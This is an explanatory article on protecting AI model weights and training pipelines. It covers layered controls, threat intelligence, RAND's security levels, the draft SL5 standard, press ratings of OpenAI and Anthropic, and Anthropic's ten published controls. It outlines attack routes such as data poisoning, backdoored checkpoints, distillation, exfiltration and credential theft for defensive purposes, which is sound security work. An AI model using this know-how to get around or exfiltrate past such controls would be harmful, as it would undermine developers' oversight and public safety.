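# Layered security and threat intelligence for AI model training, storage and deployment

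## What has to be protected, and how layers and intelligence work together

AI model security is the branch of computer security that deals with machine-learning models and the systems used to train, store and run them. It aims to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without paying for its training and without the safeguards the developer put around it. AI model security also aims to prevent tampering with the data, code and files used to make the model, since a developer may release an altered model without noticing anything wrong.

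Developers combine layers of controls, a practice called defence in depth, so that an attacker who gets past one control still meets another. They adjust the layers using threat intelligence, which is checked knowledge about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave.

### From training data to a running service

When a developer builds a language model, the data, code and weights pass through a chain of systems called the pipeline. At every stage, an attacker can find something to steal, alter or disable.

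The developer begins by gathering text from the web, buying licensed collections and downloading datasets from a model hub, a service such as Hugging Face where people store and share models and datasets. An attacker can steal private records from this data, delete it, or insert examples that change how the finished model behaves, which is called data poisoning. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a guide issued jointly with agencies from other countries, that organisations often keep such data in a single place. Poisoning is hard to find in a large dataset, especially when someone altered the data at its source. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a download matches what the publisher posted, but it can't detect changes made before then.

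The training code consists of the developer's own scripts and many outside packages. Those packages are part of the software supply chain, which is the outside software, tools, models and services that the developer's systems depend on. A thief can learn the developer's methods from the code and may find access keys left in it. An attacker who alters a popular package can run their own code on the machines of everyone who installs it. Even without an attack, a broken package will delay the work.

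Training takes place on a computing cluster, often thousands of specialised chips working on one job. The weights sit in the cluster's memory while they change, so an intruder may be able to copy them before the developer has saved anything. Other intruders want only the computing time, which is worth money. Altered settings can spoil a training run, and an interruption can waste days of expensive work.

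The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase the whole run. Each checkpoint is another copy that an attacker could steal. An attacker with write access to the storage can also replace a checkpoint with one that contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Some file formats can hold code as well as weights, so just loading a tampered file can run the attacker's code. Deleting the checkpoints and their backups could set a project back by months.

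Finally, the developer copies the finished weights to the machines that serve customers, who reach the model through an API, the interface by which other programs use it. This creates more copies of the weights, on machines that have to answer requests from strangers. Besides the weights, an attacker can target customers' conversations, or question the model in ways that reveal parts of its training data. In a distillation attack, someone collects the model's answers in bulk without permission and trains another model on them, which requires no break-in. An attacker can also alter the service without changing the weights, by changing the filters or standing instructions around the model, or take the service down with a flood of requests.

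It is hard to say how attacks are distributed across these stages. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 attacks on AI systems, of which 53.6 per cent targeted weaknesses in the model, 35.2 per cent weaknesses in the data and 11.2 per cent weaknesses in deployment. The paper adds that many attacks go unreported. The shares therefore cover only attacks that people noticed and recorded.

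Attackers also differ in their aims and capability. Opportunists scan the internet for systems left open and take whatever they find. Criminals look for data to sell or hold to ransom, while competitors want to avoid the cost of research. Insiders misuse their legitimate access. States can spend years on one target and may use zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The groups overlap, since a state can pay a criminal gang or recruit an employee. RAND, an American research organisation, bases its scale of five security levels for weights on such differences in capability.

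### Why several controls are not yet defence in depth

*Foundational Security Practices*, a July 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines defence in depth as multiple layers of controls, such that the failure of one control or set of controls does not compromise the system. Buying more products is not enough to meet this definition. Suppose a developer checks every incoming file with three malware scanners that all use the same list of known malicious files. An attacker who slightly changes a file on that list gets past all three. The developer would do better with one scanner, a sealed-off machine on which to open the file, and a rule that a colleague must approve any transfer from that machine to the training cluster.

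NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the American standards agency, likewise says in general terms that engineers should place several barriers along the path to a loss, avoid relying on any single element, and choose barriers of different kinds: technical, operational and organisational. Ideally, the early barriers prevent the loss and later ones contain it. NIST also concedes that the hardware, training and maintenance costs of diversity can outweigh the added protection.

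Controls also differ in when they act. Suppose someone tries to copy a checkpoint out of storage. This is exfiltration, which means moving data out of a protected environment without permission. Multi-party authorisation is a preventive control because a second person must approve the export, so one stolen password is not enough. An alarm that goes off when an account reads far more data than usual is a detective control. Staff apply a responsive control when they then cancel the account's access and disconnect the machine.

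These controls give one another time to work. An egress control limits where data may leave a network and how fast. It will not stop a patient thief, but at ten megabytes per second a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 28 hours to copy out, which gives staff time to respond to an alarm. Early detection also gives them more choices. NIST distinguishes a graduated response, which begins with the mildest action that could work, from an ungraduated one, which goes straight to the most drastic, and warns that without early signs of trouble the milder option may not be available. For example, a team that cannot tell which machine the intruder controls may have to halt the whole training run.

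For training data, New Zealand's NCSC considers prevention often more effective than detection, and it advises organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it there before use. Detection seems more useful for stored checkpoints than for training data, because the developer knows exactly which files should exist and who should read them, so unusual access stands out.

The Forum's brief includes such controls in a wider programme. It recommends least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access their work requires, and "quorum-based" access, which requires two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. It also recommends zero trust, under which a system keeps verifying people and devices after they have entered the network. The Forum wants developers to encrypt weights in storage and in transit, divide their networks into zones, log what staff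 do, simulate attacks on their systems and rehearse their response to a real one. Reviews should check for evidence that an attacker is already inside.

Most of these measures come from ordinary computer security, as the Forum acknowledges. The brief draws on member firms' publications and discussions with their experts, so it is good evidence of what the industry regards as a baseline but weak evidence of how fully any one firm meets it. The Forum does not estimate how much each measure contributes.

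NIST's general cybersecurity framework divides the work in a similar way, into the functions govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In December 2025, NIST issued a draft that applies these functions to AI (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### What a layer is worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yet the usual argument for layers is arithmetical, and an example with invented numbers shows both its appeal and its weak point.

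A developer protects its checkpoints with a sign-in check, an approval rule for exports and an egress control, which an attacker gets past with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. If the three fail independently, the attacker gets past all of them with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or six times in a thousand, compared with one time in ten for the strongest layer alone. The same reasoning appears in work on the behaviour of AI systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a single safety technique fails once in a hundred cases, and relying on several independent techniques instead lowers the risk to one in ten billion.

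Independence means that getting past one layer tells us nothing about the chance of getting past the others. Now suppose that the developer manages all three layers from one administrator account, and that the attacker steals this account with probability 0.05 and switches everything off. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, contains the formula for two barriers with a common cause of failure, and it extends directly to three. Write q for the probability of the shared failure and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the layers' own probabilities:

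q + (1 − q) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557

The attacker's chance rises from 0.006 to about 0.056, some nine times worse, although every layer is exactly as good as before. About nine tenths of the remaining risk now comes from the account. The developer has several ways to spend its next effort, and they are far from equal:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
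| Three layers, all under one account | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 | 0.056 |
| A fourth layer (passed with probability 0.2) under the same account | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012 | 0.051 |
| Three layers, with theft of the account half as likely | 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.006 | 0.031 |
| A fourth layer (0.2) that the account cannot switch off | 0.2 × 0.0557 | 0.011 |
| Three layers, with two separate accounts needed to switch them off | 0.0025 + 0.9975 × 0.006 | 0.0085 |

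Whether layers can fail together matters more than how many there are. A fourth layer under the same account barely reduces the risk, and no number of further layers there could bring it below 0.05. The same layer outside the account's reach cuts the risk to a fifth. Requiring two accounts helps even more, which supports multi-party authorisation, but the figure assumes that the thefts of the two accounts are independent. If both administrators fall for the same fraudulent email, most of the gain disappears.

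The example also understates the risk because it describes a single attempt. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 0.006 chance of success, has about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The simple product also leaves out the value of detection, since a developer who notices the third attempt can prevent the other ninety-seven. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a fully independent barrier may still contribute too little because it acts too late. For example, an alarm can't prevent a theft if staff read it the morning after the weights were taken.

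Layers can share a weakness even if they don't share an account. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson examined programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Later researchers found the same pattern in code written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents and found substantial overlap in their failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

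These experiments concern programming errors rather than deliberate attacks. Attacks are probably worse for the defender, because a competent attacker looks for a weakness that gets past several defenses at once, while ordinary errors are not targeted. Developers who have one AI model write security code and another review it should therefore be cautious about multiplying the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

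### What defenders learn about attackers

A developer can find some shared weaknesses by studying its own systems, but to find others it needs to know what attackers do. NIST's 2016 *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* distinguishes raw threat information from threat intelligence, which analysts have combined, interpreted and enriched to support decisions. An internet address on its own is raw information. Once an analyst has established who used it, why and how recently, a defender can decide whether to block, watch or ignore it.

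Much of this knowledge consists of indicators of compromise, which are concrete traces of an attack such as an internet address, a pattern of account use or a file hash (a code that identifies the file). Techniques describe an attacker's methods more generally. One technique is to hide a program in a software package, collect access keys when someone installs the package and send the keys to an outside server.

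Indicators expire sooner because attackers can change them easily. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks the traces attackers leave by how much trouble it causes them when defenders block each one. File hashes are at the bottom, since changing one bit of a file produces a different hash. Internet addresses come next, followed by domain names, distinctive traces on networks and machines, the attackers' tools and, at the top, their methods. An attacker who loses a tool has to find or build another and learn to use it, while one whose methods no longer work has to learn to operate differently or give up.

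*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates that attackers need under an hour to get round a file hash, a day or two to replace an internet address, and possibly months to redesign an operation whose methods defenders can recognise. Bianco thought attackers could replace addresses faster, and estimated a day or two for new domain names. These are practitioners' rough estimates, and their order is more reliable than the exact times.

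Bianco wrote after the security firm Mandiant published a detailed report on a hacking group it called APT1. Defenders eagerly discussed the report's long list of domain names. They gave much less attention to an appendix describing the behaviour of more than forty of the group's tools, though that information would have been useful to them for longer.

Indicators are still useful. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, points out that they are cheap, precise and easy to distribute, so even a small company without a specialist team can block known threats. Techniques take much more work to identify, and alarms that look for them are less precise. Indicators and techniques complement each other, as do different indicators. If an attacker rebuilds a malicious program and so escapes a ban on its hash, a block on the domain it contacts may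 still cut it off from its operator.

Old indicators can mislead defenders, because an address that once belonged to an attacker may later belong to someone harmless. In *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023) used more than a year of traffic from a real network to work out when a defender should drop them. The answer depends on how much a missed attack costs compared with continued monitoring, and they identify the range of relative costs in which it is worthwhile to keep each indicator only for a limited time.

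This kind of knowledge is still limited for AI systems. Krawczyk and colleagues list hashes of malicious model files found on Hugging Face and suggest further indicators, such as suspicious weights, odd patterns in datasets and modified training scripts. Exact hashes are particularly fragile for models, because a little extra training changes the file and therefore its hash. The researchers review methods for measuring how similar two models are, but do not test them on stolen or poisoned models. They also found that the public AI Vulnerability Database had only 40 entries on vulnerabilities and 10 reports. They consider MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used against AI systems, to be among the most mature sources.

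Intelligence helps the layers most when organisations share it. NIST quotes the security expert Tony Sager on how "one organization's detection" becomes "another's prevention". If a developer discovers the malicious package described above and shares the file's hash, others can block that file the same day, but only until the attacker changes it. If the developer also shares the technique, others can allow the machines that install software to contact only known servers, and replace permanent access keys with ones that expire quickly. Those changes also work against the next package, and they reduce the chance that one stolen key will get an attacker through several layers.

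The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an arrangement for members to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of models. The information on threats may include likely attackers, routes of attack and indicators. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum cautioned against confusing this sharing with incident reporting or incident response, which serve different purposes. For example, a developer's report of a theft to a regulator may not tell its competitors what to look for.

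## RAND's five security levels and where leading developers stand

How much protection a developer needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. Ordinary commercial products will stop an amateur but not a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and describes the protection a developer would need against each. The resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, have become a common way to describe how well a company guards its weights.

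### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists, people from the security industry and experts on insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to the weights. They kept a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

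The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software and reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or planting a job candidate. RAND left out data poisoning because it studied only the theft and copying of weights, so a high security level does not guarantee that the training data are clean.

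RAND defines each class of attacker by its "operational capacity" (OC), meaning roughly the people, time and money behind one operation:

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but legitimate access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
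| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs because a developer has to invest about as much to stop either, although some of the measures differ. It estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

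The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation. For finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that trains and runs models, the scores were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, from amateurs to the strongest states. According to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success with this vector, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent.

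The experts were to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and to count an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. Each score describes the most capable attacker in the class. The scores are therefore not the odds of stealing a leading developer's weights.

RAND used the scores to decide at which level each defence belongs. A measure against a particular vector generally enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so a developer needs to defend against it from SL4 upwards. Bribery already scores 4 for OC3, which helps explain why SL3 includes an insider threat programme. The researchers then revised the lists of measures in further rounds of consultation, so the levels reflect the experts' general judgement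 as well as the scores.

### What each level adds

A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

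Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND groups the measures by subject, such as storage or personnel, but most of them also divide into those that prevent an attack and those that reveal one:

| Level | Main preventive additions | Main detective additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls, multifactor sign-in, least privilege, best-effort encryption of weights | Access logs |
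| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, hardware security keys, guarded data centres | Logs of all sensitive interactions, tracking of weight copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated machines, restricted interfaces to the weights, multi-party authorisation, vetted supply chain | Automated alarms for unusual activity, decoy systems, frequent searches for intruders, insider threat programme |
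| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output speed, approved software only, audited hardware | Hardware protection for logs, delayed release of data for review, staff integrity tests, trial thefts of the weights |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, suppliers limited to in-house or extremely reliable ones | Rigorous device inspections, active search for unknown vulnerabilities |

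SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary security practices, applied without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a zero-day. The developer therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes everyone else work through software that lets them use the model without copying it.

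SL2 and SL3 introduce much of the monitoring, while many of the measures added at SL4 and SL5 remove ways in and out altogether. One likely reason is that a developer cannot count on noticing the strongest attackers in time. According to RAND, most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years.

RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers that share one administrator account would not count as independent.

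RAND wanted leading developers to start with measures most of them could introduce within about a year. These included gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside teams to simulate realistic attacks. In 2024, no leading developer had fully implemented the list.

### Why SL4 and SL5 are hard to reach

OC4 attackers may hold many zero-days at once, so at SL4 a developer can no longer trust ordinary software at critical points and has to build some limits into hardware. For example, a device between the weight storage and the rest of the network can cap the speed of outgoing data even if an intruder controls every computer behind it. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them.

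In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and suggested that some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what developers would need to start on early in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

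The design centres on isolation. Training and internal use of the model run on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Staff have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. The limit would frustrate a thief who had got past every other defence, but it would also obstruct training across several sites, because the machines at each site need to exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the limit. They mention one speculative alternative, in which staff carry the updates between sites once a day.

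Serving customers is harder still, because a public service has to accept requests from the internet. RAND thought developers would need new hardware to serve customers at SL5. The draft standard instead focuses on a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research.

The chips would also have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them or handles the chip itself. Manufacturers need to include such features before they finalise a design, so a developer cannot order them when the need arises. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial suppliers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

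The draft's rules for buildings draw on ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows except where safety codes require them, and people must enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors. The racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power, because a well-equipped spy can extract information from those emissions.

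Staff vetting may be the security problem that companies are least able to solve alone. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the custodians of the weights undergo a new check every 13 months. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two custodians must be present. But a private employer can't draw on government records or intelligence as a state can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be enough against the strongest states.

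### From NIST's catalogue to controls for AI

The draft standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The catalogue states many controls in general terms and leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of those blanks and adds guidance for a particular kind of system.

Control AC-3(2), for example, requires two authorised people to approve actions specified by the organisation. Thiergart and colleagues apply it especially to operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of them must be a custodian. The developer can enforce the rule cryptographically by giving each person part of a secret, so neither can act alone.

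Control CM-7(5) blocks every program not on an approved list. Inside a weight enclave, code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers would struggle to work like this all day, so the draft lets both researchers and AI models that conduct experiments run unreviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network, on confined machines with few privileges.

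Under control AC-4 and its extensions, all data from outside first enters a physically separate staging area. Automated tools search it for poisoned examples and for inputs meant to manipulate a model, and people review what the tools set aside. This is the weakest of the three controls because, according to the draft, even the best available tools cannot reliably detect the work of a sophisticated attacker. Reviewers may never see a poisoned file that the tools miss.

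The draft is a partial first version of a design that no developer has yet shown to work as a whole. NIST's own overlays for AI are at an earlier stage and have a more modest aim. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including generative AI, AI agents and security controls for AI developers. NIST published the concept in August 2025 and renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

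NIST hoped to publish the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, the latest draft on the project page was still an annotated outline from January, which covers predictive AI rather than the developers of large language models. The outline assumes a "moderate"-impact system (NIST, 2026), whereas the plan for SL5 is to build on the stricter baselines for high-impact and classified systems. NIST's overlays will also be voluntary. For now, a developer that wants detailed controls against foreign states will find more in the SL5 draft, despite its gaps.

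### Why research secrets are harder to contain

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge it used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to this knowledge, which includes new model designs, training methods and ways of running a model more cheaply. The paper cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that steals such methods could save years of work.

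A developer can keep weights, which are large files, on a few guarded machines, but a research idea may be very small and exist in code, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Workshop participants told the researchers that some of the most important ideas in the field, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Limits on outgoing data work well against the theft of a terabyte of weights, but they don't prevent people from revealing an idea in conversation.

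A thief can use stolen weights almost immediately, but a stolen training method is useless until the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. After that, the method can improve every model the thief trains.

The researchers consulted 20 experts, identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) that match RAND's classes of attacker. The experts considered human intelligence gathering and careless disclosure highly feasible for every class, even amateurs, but in the study of model weights, bribery scored only 1 for the two weakest classes. An amateur is unlikely to persuade an employee to steal a very large file, but might hear something useful at a conference.

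The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person learns only the parts of a project that their work requires. At ISL1 and ISL2, this involves little more than good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and separate network zones, while ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to reduce productivity more than equivalent protection of weights would, because researchers make progress by talking to one another. A developer may reasonably choose different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas.

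OpenAI introduced a form of compartmentalisation called "information tenting" in 2024, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a 2025 *Financial Times* report. While the company was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices.

### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

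On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited security assessments and attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

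In the responses the press reported, neither company disputed the rating. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI called model security a main priority and said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic agreed that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment, and called the task a national security matter that requires industry and government to cooperate. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*, adds that Anthropic had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for its development computers.

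The rating is easier to believe for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic had already published something similar. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against states using advanced methods. It added that it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about insiders deserved more press attention. Most coverage was about Chinese hackers, whom SL3 would not reliably stop anyway, but a company below SL3 may also be vulnerable to its own employees and to well-organised criminals.

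The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Babel reports that by 2025 the company kept much of its technology on systems without an internet connection, used fingerprint checks for some rooms, and required specific approval for any internet connection. Some of this resembles RAND's measures for SL4. However, a developer reaches a level only when it also has all the measures for the levels below it, so a developer with a few advanced controls can still rate below SL3.

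The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for policymakers, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, ynet noted that the Financial Times had presented no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

RAND does, however, count at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. People outside the company already had access to each model before it leaked. The lack of a confirmed break-in is only mildly reassuring, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

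### How much weight the scale can bear

RAND's numbers are a summary of expert opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or verbal answers. The researchers settled on what they call a "center of mass" instead of calculating an average, and they overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the expert's claim. This method is sensible when states hide their best operations, but nobody can check the results the way they could check a measured failure rate.

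The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels, which matter most in the debate about foreign states. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, and whether limits on outgoing data work at all.

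Some scores may already be out of date. In 2024, the experts gave the strongest states only 3 out of 5 for exploiting weaknesses in the encryption or authentication of an access control system. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although Daily Sabah reports that American officials did not think the danger was immediate or widespread. The experts also gave criminal groups and industrial spies only 2 out of 5 for copying a model through distillation. Within a year, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. The accusation gives some reason to think the score was too low, though it is not proof.

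RAND offers the levels as guidelines, not as part of a compliance regime, so two competent assessors could rate the same company differently. A single rating also can't show differences within a company. RAND treats training, research, internal use, public services and copies on customers' premises as separate environments, and a developer may guard one much better than another. Strong protection in one does not make up for weakness elsewhere, since a thief needs only one unprotected copy of the model.

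The scale does not specify how much security a given model should have. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow research. Anthropic's six-week delay gives some idea of how much, even for a company that is still well short of SL5. RAND suggests that better interfaces can reduce the conflict between security and research, because restricting access to the weights hinders researchers less if they can run experiments on a model without copying it. At SL4 and above, the experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

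### What the law requires

California and the European Union both expect developers to protect weights, but neither requires a particular RAND level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside non-state groups, and choose suitable measures. These attackers closely resemble RAND's OC3, so a signatory that falls short of SL3 may have trouble showing that its protection is adequate. Signatories must also report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights.

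## Anthropic's published controls for protecting model weights

A rating such as SL3 gives little idea of which controls a developer has installed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is more specific and lists ten notable controls that protect the weights of the company's Claude models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 contains the same list, as does its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August report also includes the ten controls.

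The controls support a standard called ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models that could meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example. The standard has separate parts on preventing misuse of the service and theft of the weights. When Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, it said its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. By February 2026, the standard covered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not the smaller Haiku 4.5.

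### What each control does

The table follows the order in which an outside attacker would probably meet the controls, which differs from Anthropic's own order.

| Control | How it works | Attack step it blocks or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Staff sign in with a physical token tied to the real site's address | Blocks the theft of sign-in details through a fake page |
| Device authorisation | Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights | Blocks sign-in from the attacker's own computer |
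| Binary allowlisting | Staff computers run only approved programs | Blocks malware that has reached a laptop |
| Hourly re-authentication | Privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour | Cuts short the use of a stolen session |
| Network source rules | Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks | Blocks the use of stolen credentials from elsewhere |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to weights | Blocks one compromised or dishonest person from gaining access alone |
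| Network segmentation | Barriers separate systems of different sensitivity | Blocks movement from a less sensitive system towards the weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Blocks copying to the attacker's own cloud account |
| Egress bandwidth limits | The network caps the speed at which data can leave | Slows the removal of weights and makes it easier to notice |
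| Central monitoring | Software gathers logs in one place and flags unusual patterns | Reveals suspicious activity at any step |

Hardware keys protect against phishing much better than codes sent by text message. An employee fooled by a fake login page will type the code into it, and the attacker can enter it on the real page seconds later. A hardware key instead produces a cryptographic response tied to the address the browser is visiting, so a response made for the fake address won't work at the real one, even if the employee notices nothing wrong.

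Storage restrictions and bandwidth limits both concern the last step of a theft, but they cover different routes. The storage restrictions are meant to stop a thief from copying the weights to another account within the same cloud service. Such a copy can take place entirely on the provider's network, where a limit on Anthropic's outgoing traffic might have no effect.

Anthropic sorts attacks into six categories: compromised staff devices, supply chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have) and exfiltration. None of the ten controls is aimed mainly at physical attacks, and only binary allowlisting does much against supply chain attacks. Allowlisting will not help if a supplier's approved program arrives with malicious code in it. The list of controls is not complete, so Anthropic may have other measures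 for these attacks.

Anthropic also describes its programme as combining preventive, detective and responsive controls. Most of the ten controls are preventive, and central monitoring is the main detective one. None is primarily responsive, though short sessions limit the damage from an intrusion.

### A stolen credential, step by step

If an attacker steals an Anthropic employee's password through a fake sign-in page, the hardware key should still block the login, because the real site also requires a response from the key, which the attacker does not have. Device authorisation should also block the login if the attacker's computer does not belong to the company.

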